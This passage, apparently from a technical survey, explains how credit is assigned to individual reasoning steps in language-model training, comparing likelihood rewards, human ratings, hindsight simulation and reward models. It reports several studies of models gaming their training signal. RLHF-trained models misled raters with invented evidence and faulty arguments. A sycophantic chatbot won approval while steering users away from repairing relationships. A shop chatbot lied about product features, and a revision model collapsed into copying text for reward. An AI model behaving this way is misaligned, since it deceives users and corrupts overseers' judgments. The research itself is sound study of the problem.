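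The evidence for the reflection reward is modest. Used alone, it lowered an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on one creative writing test from 71.9 to 68.6. Using both rewards raised the score from 71.9 to 72.9, a gain smaller than the reported standard deviation of about two points. The gain was clearer on a second writing test, from 76.6 to 78.2. Jiang and colleagues also compared the likelihood ranking with GPT-4o's scores on 50 writing prompts and found an average rank correlation of 0.58, but the comparison covered whole traces, not single steps.

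*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual search steps. Its model answers factual questions by searching a collection of documents. For each search, the method compares the log-probability of the reference answer given the documents found with the average given documents from unrelated questions. It credits the difference only to the words of the search query. The model can therefore learn even when all its final answers are wrong. On average, IG-Search did 1.6 percentage points better than the best method that scored only whole responses.

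Liang and colleagues cut negative credit to a tenth of its value, because with full penalties for unhelpful searches the model could learn to stop searching. They also divided the credit by the length of the query, because otherwise the model could get more credit by writing longer queries.

### Why long answers cause trouble

VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the reference. If a reference has 258 tokens and each has a probability of 0.7, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁰. No realistic change in the reasoning would make that number large enough to learn from.

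In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) confirmed the problem by training small Llama and Qwen models on written proofs. The models learned almost nothing from the VeriFree reward. A log-probability reward avoids vanishing numbers by turning the product into a sum, but models trained with it only matched ordinary fine-tuning, which trains directly on the references without reasoning. During this training, the Llama model's traces shrank from 474 tokens to nine.

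Kwiatkowski and colleagues have no complete explanation. From the start, the reference answer was less likely after longer traces, so training favoured short ones. Training also made the reference answers more likely, so the models could improve without reasoning. Forcing the traces to stay long made performance worse. They note that another group beat ordinary fine-tuning with a similar reward, but only after about ten times as much training.

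*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead of multiplying them. In the paper's example, raising the first of three token probabilities from 0.01 to 0.05, with the others fixed at 0.7 and 0.9, multiplies the product by five but raises the average only from 0.537 to 0.55. The first token's probability might be that low because the reference used an unusual synonym. Switching from averages to products lowered accuracy on a test of applying scientific theorems from 55.4% to 33.5%. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, so a trace gets no credit for a reference that was easy to predict anyway.

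### The few words that depend on the reasoning

An average avoids the problem of vanishing numbers, but it gives weight to every word, and most words in a long answer are about equally likely whatever the reasoning trace contains. In *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (DRO), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, estimate that only 2% to 3% of the tokens in a typical reference depend noticeably on the trace, and often less than 1% for legal contracts.

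In one of their examples, a model is asked to revise a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers. In the first trace, the model works out that a section has moved and adjusts the paragraph. In the second, it gives up. The plain average ranks the second trace higher, because the first made a single token, "2", less likely. The tokens that reflected the quality of the reasoning included "gives", "existing" and a full stop, which a person reading the reference would not have picked out as important.

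A short calculation shows how this gets worse with length. Suppose one token in a reference of t tokens carries a real difference δ between traces, and each of the others varies randomly with standard deviation σ₀. Averaging shrinks the difference to δ/t but the noise only to about σ₀/√t. The signal relative to the noise is then

(δ/t) / (σ₀/√t) = δ / (σ₀√t)

A reference four times as long halves it. If the random variations are positively correlated, the signal fades even faster, in proportion to 1/t.

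DRO replaces the equal weights with the Reasoning Reflection Reward, or R3. For trace i it is

rᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ · clip(π(yⱼ | x, zᵢ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁), 0.05, 0.85)

wⱼ = exp(ωσⱼ) / Σₖ exp(ωσₖ)

Here yⱼ is the j-th token of the reference, and π is its probability given the trace and the reference's earlier tokens. The model writes 16 traces for each question, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of that token's probability across them. Tokens whose probability varies more get more weight, and the constant ω, usually between 1 and 2, sets how much more. Clipping sets probabilities above about 0.85 to 0.85 and those below about 0.05 to 0.05, since changes at those extremes are mostly noise.

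Suppose the reference answer to the start-up question is "Join once they pay", treated as four tokens. Trace A includes the fact that the user's savings cover six weeks. Trace B contains only enthusiasm about the friend's company.

| Token | Trace A | Trace B | Standard deviation | Weight (ω = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.233 |
| once | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.302 |
| they | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.233 |
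| pay | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.233 |
| Plain average | 0.615 | 0.620 | | |
| R3 | 0.614 | 0.591 | | |

The word "once" separates the two traces, because after trace B the model is more likely to write "Join now" instead. The plain average scores B slightly higher, while R3 scores A higher. The choice of measure matters more than these small gaps suggest, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group. With two traces, the better one gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however close their scores are.

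The weighting favors informative tokens only mildly. A probability can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so with ω = 2 no token can weigh more than about 2.7 times as much as another. Six informative tokens in a reference of 258 would hold at most about 6% of the weight, up from 2.3% with equal weights. The paper defines σⱼ using probabilities, but its illustration shows the spread of log-probabilities, which would make the weights differ more.

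R3's weights show which tokens of the reference depended on the reasoning, but the whole trace shares one score. To credit individual steps, we could hold the weights fixed and calculate R3 after each step, as OPERA does with log-probability, but DRO doesn't do this.

### Results in four fields

Xu and colleagues tested DRO on revising scientific paragraphs, answering medical questions, reviewing legal contracts and calculating from financial reports. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for the first three and a smaller model for finance. The first two columns show how often a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

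| Reward | Revision (win rate, %) | Medicine (win rate, %) | Contracts (F1 score) | Finance (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.1 | 58.1 |
| Average log-probability | 49.5 | 48.0 | 73.6 | 66.4 |
| Average probability, as in RLPR | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| R3 alone | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| R3 with rubric gates | 61.6 | 56.1 | 80.8 | – |
| Full DRO | 63.7 | 57.6 | 84.5 | 68.4 |

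The paper labels the second row VeriFree, but VeriFree itself uses the product of the probabilities. Full DRO also leaves out most questions on which the trace hardly changes how likely the reference answer is. This filter removed more than 80% of the training questions in every field except contracts. In finance, where a program can check the numerical answer, training on correctness reached 69.0%, only slightly better than DRO.

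R3 helped most in revision, where references are long and few of their words depend on the reasoning. There it matched the plain average's best performance in a third of the training steps. The gains don't seem to come from copying the references, since fine-tuning directly on them lowered the win rate in revision to 43.1%.

However, the judge of the revisions saw the expert's version and chose whichever candidate better reflected its changes. The test therefore favoured closeness to the reference, as the training did, and could not show whether DRO had made the model worse at finding good revisions the expert hadn't thought of.

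### When every answer in the group is useless

Without the gates, training on paragraph revision sometimes collapsed. The model stopped changing the paragraph and still received high rewards. This is likely because an expert's revision keeps much of the original wording, so a trace that leads to copying the paragraph makes much of the reference probable.

GRPO made this worse. Even when none of the 16 answers made a meaningful revision, their R3 scores differed slightly, and dividing by their small standard deviation turned those differences into full-sized advantages. Training then reinforced whichever of these answers happened to score best.

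Xu and colleagues responded with pass/fail gates. For each question, the original model reads the reference and writes up to ten yes/no criteria that the reference satisfies. A group of answers can affect training only if it passes two tests:

- At least one answer in the group meets each criterion.
- The quarter of answers with the highest R3 scores each meet at least 60% of the criteria.

If a group fails, training skips it and tries the question again later. About 20% of groups were skipped in revision and 10% in medicine. Adding the criteria to the reward as a graded score worked much worse. The win rate in revision was 54.6%, lower than with R3 alone, and the same collapse occurred because useless answers could still earn some reward.

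The gates apply to finished answers, so a poor step can still receive credit if the answer passes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that R3 can reward flawed reasoning that happens to make the reference answer more likely.

### Two good answers to the same question

In advice, the main trouble is that the reference is only one of several good answers. The previous section followed the shares of "stay", "go" and "wait until the company can pay" as the model reasoned about the start-up. If we treat those shares as the probability of the reference, the gains depend heavily on which answer the expert wrote:

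| Step | Gain if the reference is "wait" | Gain if the reference is "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| Savings cover six weeks | +0.18 | +0.41 |
| A flat refusal could hurt the friend | +0.41 | −0.29 |
| Reassuring summary | −0.81 | +0.51 |

One sensible expert could easily recommend waiting and another staying. The friendship step is the most helpful of the three under one expert's reference and the only harmful one under the other's. The rubric gates wouldn't correct this, because their criteria come from the same reference. A sound trace that led to a third option, such as helping the friend at weekends, would score badly against either reference.

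The obvious remedy is to use several references, and Xu and colleagues suggest averaging R3 over them. But the result depends on how we combine them. If we average the log-probabilities of "wait" and "stay", the summary scores −0.15, because it makes one good answer more likely and the other less likely. If we add the two probabilities first, it scores +0.05. Adding makes more sense when either answer would do. Zhou and colleagues found that including equivalent answers helped only slightly in mathematics, but those were different ways of writing the same answer.

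A step can also make the reference more likely by including a phrase the expert often uses in references, such as "keep a financial cushion", even if it adds nothing to the argument. The model doesn't see the reference while reasoning, but it can learn the expert's habits over many questions. R3 may even add to the problem, since it gives more weight to any word whose probability varies between traces, whether the cause is reasoning or style.

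*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026), which trains one model to rewrite questions for another, treats a sharp rise in the predictability of the answer as a sign that the rewritten question has leaked the answer. A large gain can therefore be evidence of either good reasoning or a leaked answer. The wording of DRO's answers did not become much closer to that of the references. In revision, their score on a common measure of overlap rose from 56.4 to 61.7, whereas training directly for overlap reached 77.2. To test a single step, we could paraphrase the reference several ways and check whether the gain remains.

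### Where a reference is good enough

A reference works best when experts would word their answers differently but agree on the substance. Contract review fits well because the task is to decide whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each of 17 fixed statements. Medical questions with settled answers also fit well, as do revisions where a reviewer has asked for a particular change. Xu and colleagues say DRO isn't suitable for creative writing without references. Jiang and colleagues train on creative writing using one reference response for each prompt, but a story can be excellent without resembling the reference.

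The reference doesn't have to be perfect. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human references with ones written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the trained model's win rate fell from 63.7% to 57.4% in revision and from 57.6% to 55.1% in medicine. The Claude references themselves had win rates of 58.9% and 56.5% against the original model, so training brought the model almost up to their level.

For personal advice, it may be easier to write down what the user wants than what the user should do. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a clarifying question by how much the user's reply raises the log-probability of the user's true goal, G*:

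gain = log P(G* | x, question, reply) − log P(G* | x)

By Bayes' theorem, this equals the logarithm of the ratio between how likely the reply is from someone with that goal and how likely it is overall. Suppose 60% of people who mainly want security would say they couldn't manage for long without a wage, and 20% of everyone who asks about joining a start-up would say the same. If this user says so and security is their real goal, the question that drew the reply gets a credit of log 3, or about 1.1. This method credits a useful question without assuming that one recommendation is right. But someone has to know the user's goal during training, and people who ask for advice are often still working out what they want.

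## Human judgment of answers and advice

People can judge the answers a model writes, including good ones that no expert had thought of. An expert who writes a reference answer, by contrast, has to commit to one view before seeing the model's answer. People might choose the better of two answers, rate one on its own, or report weeks later how the advice turned out.

### Choosing, rating and reporting back

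Suppose we want to use comparisons to credit the sentence about the user's savings. We have the model finish its answer once from just before the sentence and once from just after it, then ask someone which advice is better. If people prefer the second answer in 60% of such pairs, the sentence's credit is 0.10, the difference between 0.60 and the 0.50 expected by chance.

Comparing two answers is easy because it needs no scale, but the result doesn't record how much better one answer is. If a sentence in the reasoning made every answer slightly clearer, the answers written with it could win nearly every comparison. If a sentence prevented a disastrous recommendation in a tenth of the answers and left the others as good as before, the answers written with it would win only about 55% of comparisons. It would take nearly 800 pairs to reliably distinguish 55% from chance.

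Ratings record the size of a difference, and a step's credit is the change it makes to the average rating. But ratings also depend on how well the rater knows the model. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How competent and useful people found it depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had personal information about them. If people rated the answers without the step on Monday and the answers with it on Friday, the change in rating would combine the effect of the step with the effect of familiarity.

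Either kind of judgment is expensive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long text, and paid them $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one. At those rates, judging 50 answers from each of the six points in the five-step start-up trace would cost $450 to $900 and take up to 15 hours. Judging the 15,000 answers from a 300-step trace would cost $22,500 to $45,000 and take up to 750 hours. With career advice, we couldn't pay raters extra for correct judgments, because we have no checker to identify them.

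Later reports are even harder to use for step credit. Each person can act on only one answer, so researchers would have to randomly give different people the advice from before or after the savings sentence and compare the groups. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation on well-being would take about 1,570 people in each group. At the $20 an hour that Akbulut and colleagues paid, crediting one step would cost about $27,000 for a single 26-minute session with both groups, not including any follow-up.

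The trial by Luettgau and colleagues shows what such a design can detect. Giving GPT-4o the user's personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. It also slightly raised well-being two to three weeks later, compared with impersonal advice. But these effects came from changing a whole conversation, and changing one sentence in a trace will usually have a smaller effect.

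People can also score steps directly. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), clinicians judged each step of a chatbot's conversation for safety, appropriateness and completeness, and users rated the whole experience right afterwards. Scoring steps directly doesn't require rerunning the model, but it measures how good a step looks rather than how much it changed the answer. Readers may not be able to tell which steps changed the answer.

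### How far experts agree

Medicine has the best data on whether expert raters agree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer met a given criterion. Two physicians usually judged each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Raw agreement can flatter the raters, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

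κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the same benchmark, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria. Chance alone would have produced about 50%, so kappa was 0.51. The physicians' total scores for each case differed by 0.235 on average, on a scale where 1 is full marks, and many reasoning steps change the score by less than that.

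Agreement also depends on what the experts are judging. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), physicians agreed 77% of the time on one set of teaching cases and 88% on emergency-room cases. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), individual physicians had kappas of 0.64 to 0.81 when judging whether a model had matched the right evidence to the case, but 0.48 to 0.69 when judging whether it had applied that evidence properly. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), the average kappa for whether an answer was correct was 0.61, but agreement on question difficulty was only 0.21 by a similar measure. Most of the useful steps in career advice apply facts to a situation, so we should probably expect agreement at the lower end of these ranges or below.

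If disagreement is just noise, more ratings will average it out. Suppose the model writes m answers from some point and k people rate each one. Let σₐ² be the variance in quality between answers and σᵣ² the variance between ratings of the same answer. If the rating errors are independent, the variance of the average rating is

σₐ²/m + σᵣ²/(mk)

With money for 100 ratings, it is better to have 100 answers rated once than ten answers rated ten times, because the first term is ten times smaller. But with only one rating per answer, nobody can see whether people disagree about the same answer.

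Having the same physician judge both sides of a step would cancel out that physician's general leniency, but Borgohain and Mariathas found that leniency accounts for only 2.4% of the variance in judgments. The criterion accounts for 15.8%, and the other 81.8% is specific to the case or to how a particular physician reacted to it. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good answers and split on borderline ones. This pattern arises partly because the study measured quality by the same votes, but it held up when the researchers left out the vote they were predicting. Raters are therefore least reliable on answers where a step could change the verdict.

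### More convincing without being more correct

Raters can also agree with each other and be wrong. Wen and colleagues tested the effects of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect people's judgments, train a reward model to imitate them, and then train the language model to score well on the reward model. The researchers chose tasks with right answers so they could compare human approval with correctness.

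In the first task, a seven-billion-parameter model answered two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the second, a similar model wrote programs, and raters had ten minutes to test them. After RLHF, the share of correct answers barely changed, but raters approved answers more often, by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward model, and by 14.3 points on the programs.

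The researchers then looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading questions, approval of these wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. Training thus raised the rate of false passes, f in the earlier discussion of imperfect graders, by about 24 percentage points.

Raters said the model had persuaded them of wrong answers by picking out or inventing supporting evidence, making consistent but untrue arguments, and using subtly faulty claims about cause and effect. On the programming task, it wrote less readable code with fewer of the errors people usually look for, and its faulty programs passed the simple tests that raters wrote. However, the reward on this task came from the two simplest available tests, chosen to imitate raters' habits, rather than from human judgments.

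The experiment used small models and hurried raters. The correct answers to the reading questions also came from people, but those people had no time limit. So the experiment shows only that quick human judgment makes a poor training target. Giving raters an AI assistant could save time, but the assistant can also mislead them. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two items that three raters working alone all judged correctly, while three others with AI help all got them wrong. In one, raters had to guess which reply a user had preferred, and the assistant praised the other reply for its "thoughtful concluding paragraph". These are selected examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

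Current models have even more scope to win approval by persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) found across 18,978 conversations that AI was reliably more persuasive than expert humans, largely because it could supply more information faster. Checking facts might not remove this advantage. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims scored above the study's accuracy threshold.

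### Advice that people like

Flattery is another way to gain approval. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a chatbot that tended to endorse what they had done or one that didn't. Those who used the endorsing chatbot rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again, but they were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In a companion experiment with written scenarios, that drop was 28%.

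The scenarios are stronger evidence than the participants' own conflicts that this advice was worse, because an online community had judged the person in each scenario to be in the wrong. No one had judged the participants' conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*, with 2,405 participants in three experiments. Even one conversation with a sycophantic model reduced people's willingness to take responsibility.

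People also prefer sycophantic assistants when they can choose. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 54.6% of participants picked a sycophantic assistant over a neutral one and a challenging one, often because they felt it understood them best. Yet people assigned to the sycophantic assistant became less satisfied with their real social lives than the comparison group.

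However, more flattery doesn't always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same OpenAI model four sets of instructions. About 400 people discussed policy questions with it or got its feedback on their emails. On a separate test in which a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but they rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary model. The finished emails were about equally good in every group.

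Even expert approval may not predict whether advice helps. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular human replies on Reddit, and ranked GPT-4o above the newer GPT-5 on nearly every measure. But in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, advice from GPT-4o left people no better off than a chat about hobbies. Both results can be true because the studies used different comparisons, but an expert's ranking can't replace following up with people to see whether the advice helped.

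The same trial shows why a follow-up on advice needs a control group. People who said they had followed the model's advice rated how much better it made them feel about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't followed it. The difference was just as large among people who had only talked about hobbies, so it doesn't show that the advice was good. People who are ready to change something in their lives may be more likely both to follow suggestions and to feel better. In an exploratory analysis, people were also more likely to follow advice from conversations with more flattery, so counting how many people follow the advice could reward flattery.

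A good answer also helps only if the user can use it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Working alone from the full scenario, the language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using those models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than a control group that used its usual methods, mostly internet searches. Some users left out important symptoms, and others didn't use the models' correct suggestions. So a step that asks the user a question, or narrows five possibilities to two, could be worth more than a rater would guess from reading the answer.

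### Which steps approval rewards

These experiments compared models and whole conversations, not single steps, but we can apply the earlier arithmetic to their findings. Suppose half of the model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of right answers and 47% of wrong ones. A step that corrects a mistake and raises the share of right answers to 70% gets a credit of 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.066, about a third of its true advantage. A step that only adds a misleading quotation, raising approval of wrong answers to 70%, gets a credit of 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.115. The 47% and 70% approval rates for wrong answers are close to those Wen and colleagues measured before and after training, and the other numbers are invented.

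If the misleading quotation comes first, the credit for the correction falls to 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, because raters can barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones after reading the quotation. One persuasive step can therefore make the useful steps after it look unimportant.

In the start-up trace, the reassuring summary is likely to gain the most credit, and extra detail should do well too. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people voted between pairs of answers to their own questions, and the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes, though some of those longer answers were surely also better. The savings sentence is an objection, so it will probably lose credit if the user is hoping to hear "go".

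The friendship step is at risk for another reason. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot's responses were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, yet users rated them more highly. A step about how the decision looks to the friend may therefore get little or no credit from the user, though it could be the most useful part of the trace. A silent check that prevents an error nobody would have noticed also gets no credit.

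### Judging with hindsight

One remedy is to show raters what happened before asking for their verdict. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They start from the observation that someone who rates advice on the spot is really predicting how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort the prediction:

rating on the spot ≈ expected benefit, given what the rater believes after reading the answer

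rating in hindsight ≈ expected benefit, given what a simulator predicts will follow from the user's decision

The simulator doesn't see the conversation, so rosy wording can't make its prediction rosier.

In the main test, a chatbot served customers in a shop and could see product features that the customers couldn't. Buying nothing gave the customer a benefit of 0, and buying an unsuitable product gave −1. For a suitable product, the benefit was the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a $400 product would have been enough scored 0.8. During training, a larger language model acted as the customer, the rater and the simulator. When it rated the chatbot immediately, satisfaction rose through training but the true benefit fell, and the chatbot learned to say that televisions had features they lacked. When it rated the chatbot with hindsight, both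 satisfaction and true benefit rose.

Liang and colleagues then tried two of the trained chatbots on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

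People judging on the spot could hardly tell the two chatbots apart. A reasoning step that falsely claimed a television had 8K resolution would have kept its credit until the customer discovered the error.

These people learned a simple fact, whether the product met their requirement. The result is good evidence for accurate hindsight, but it doesn't show that a model can simulate the year after someone joins a friend's start-up. Liang and colleagues say that more complex situations will need other forms of simulation. They also argue that the simulator's errors don't harm honesty, because those errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. That is true of the chatbot's wording but not of its recommendation. Suppose going and staying would be equally good for this user, but the simulator scores staying at 0.7 and going at 0.4. Any step that moves 20 percentage points of the model's answers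 from "go" to "stay" then gets a credit of 0.06, though its true advantage is zero. Training would therefore reinforce the simulator's bias against start-ups.

There is evidence that simulators get people and probabilities wrong. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people had. Their performance on a given scenario was also unrelated to real people's performance on it. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) studied models that predict how likely different outcomes are. Training initially accurate models on comparisons of which outcome seemed more realistic moved 33 to 43 percentage points of their probability onto outcomes that the correct distribution excluded. A simulator trained this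 way could give raters a plausible story about an outcome that never happens.

Real outcomes avoid these errors but may not show whether the advice was good. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly gave patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before their appointments, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. Access lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Patients with access were less satisfied with their consultations, and their short-term outcomes were no worse. Some of the prescriptions they didn't receive may have been unnecessary and others useful, and the researchers decline to say whether patients were better off overall. A rater with all these results would still have to decide how to weigh unnecessary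 prescriptions against unnecessary tests.

### When raters want different things

Suppose the model adds the sentence "Nobody should give up a wage without six months of savings." Of the people who rate the resulting advice, 60% care most about security and 40% care most about adventure.

| Raters | Approval before the sentence | Approval after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security (60%) | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
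| Adventure (40%) | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Everyone | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0 |

The average credit is 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0, so the sentence looks like filler even though it matters to everyone. Training on the average would neither encourage nor discourage it. The zero also depends on who was on the panel. With 70% security-minded raters the credit would be +0.05, and with 50% it would be −0.05. Averaging also rests on the value judgment that a point of approval counts the same whoever gives it, so a smaller group with stronger feelings can cancel out a larger one.

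We could instead report the credit for each group separately, as +0.2 and −0.3. This doesn't take many more ratings, because a random panel of about 150 people on each side of the sentence could detect both effects. But we need to know which groups to use. If we divided the raters by age, and young and old were equally likely to prefer security, each age group would average zero again. Someone has to decide which differences between people deserve their own score, and then which score to train on. Using the score from the user's own group respects the user's values, but it favours steps that people like the user already agree with, and a user with six weeks of savings may need to hear the other side.

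A second option is to report the spread alongside the average. The standard deviation of the sentence's effect across raters is √(0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3²), or about 0.24, which shows that the sentence isn't filler. Simple approval counts can't reveal this spread, because approval is 54% on both sides. To measure it, we need to know the raters' groups or have the same people judge answers from both sides.

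A developer could go further and penalise disagreement. *DARC* (2026) does this when choosing between finished answers. In one of its examples, five people scored an answer 3, 8, 6, 7 and 6. The first person found it repetitive, and the second found it thorough. The method chose a shorter answer, which the first four people scored 7, 7, 8 and 8. That seems a clear improvement, since the complaint was about style. The same rule is more questionable when people disagree about values. If we subtract half the standard deviation from the average, the sentence about six months of savings gets −0.12, which is lower than the score of a pleasantry that raises everyone's approval by 0.01. The penalty protects people from advice they would strongly dislike, but it does so by favouring steps that nobody minds.

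Raters could also discuss the case and then judge again. This should help most when they disagree because they have assumed different facts. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, but these problems explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Real medical uncertainty made no difference, perhaps because physicians can agree that a question is uncertain.

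In the start-up case, some of the adventurous raters may have pictured a user with no dependants. If half of them changed sides after learning that the user has a child, the groups would be 80% and 20%, and the sentence's credit would rise to +0.10. Deliberation favors considered views over first reactions, which seems reasonable for advice about a major decision, but it also favors whoever argues best. *JHealthBench-L* sent its physicians' disagreements to a further review that settled on one label, which is practical for grading but removes the split from the final score. If the two groups still disagree once they have the same facts, the disagreement is probably about values, and a single label would only replace one group's judgment with the other's.

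## Reward models that score answers or steps

Paying people to judge every rerun of a long trace is too expensive, so developers usually collect a limited number of human choices and train a reward model to predict the rest. The reward model can score any new answer almost instantly. If people liked misleading quotations and a comforting tone, it will probably score those highly too, and it will also make mistakes of its own.

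### Turning choices into scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose the model scores career advice that mentions the savings at 1.2 and advice that leaves them out at 0.8. The gap of 0.4 means the model predicts that about 60% of people would choose the first. Training minimises −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the choice each person made. This is 0.51 if they chose the first answer and 0.91 if they chose the second. The lower P is, the more training shifts the scores in favour of the chosen answer. If 60 out of 100 people choose the first answer, these shifts cancel out when the gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

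The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the score usually comes from a small layer added to a language model, and that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predictions. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing on its own. This isn't a problem for step credit, which compares answers to the same question.

Each choice leaves out information, which is a bigger problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of someone choosing between two medical answers. The choice doesn't show how much that person valued caution and how much they valued brevity, so the reward model has to infer this from many such choices. The model also can't distinguish a mild preference that everyone shares from a divided public. The gap between the two answers' scores is 0.41 whether everyone would choose the first answer 60% of the time or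 60% of people would always choose it and the other 40% never would.

The simplest way to credit a step with a reward model is to have it grade completed reruns that start just before the step and just after it, then subtract the "before" average from the "after" average. This replaces the human raters but still requires the reruns. Researchers have tried several ways to get step scores from a single trace instead.

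### Scoring an unfinished answer

A reward model can score text that stops anywhere, so we can score the trace after each step and take the differences:

credit of step j = r(x, s₁, …, sⱼ) − r(x, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁)

These credits would be true advantages, with the reward model's score as the outcome, if the score of each partial answer equalled the average final score of the answers that might follow from it. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a Bradley-Terry model trained only on complete answers may give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. If it scored every unfinished answer at zero, for example, the last token would get all the credit.

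In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tested how often reward models pick the preferred of two answers when given both in full, and when given only the first half of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Base model | Complete answers, ordinary training | First halves, ordinary training | First halves, Nikulkov's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
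| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

The last column shows that the first halves contained plenty of information that the ordinary models weren't using. Nikulkov's training adds two penalties, one for the squared difference between each partial score and the final score, and one for the squared difference between neighbouring partial scores. If half of the answers that begin in a certain way finally score 3 and half score 1, the first penalty is smallest when that beginning scores 2, which is the beginning's value. The penalties hardly changed accuracy on complete answers.

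In one example, a response listing the first ten Fibonacci numbers gave 10 instead of 8. The retrained model's score fell sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct. The ordinary model's score fluctuated throughout.

However, these partial scores predict how the answers in the training data would have continued, and other models may have written those answers. If weaker models usually follow "your savings cover six weeks" with bad advice, the sentence will get a low score even in the trace of a model that would use it well. Nikulkov also found that the scores only approximate the true averages, with larger errors early in the response. People usually compare answers without seeing the reasoning behind them, so a reward model trained on their choices may have had few reasoning traces in its training data.

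Rashid and colleagues propose the simpler remedy of labeling every beginning of a preferred answer as preferred too. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) also trains on partial answers but gives the shorter ones less weight, because they offer less to judge.

### Training a model on steps

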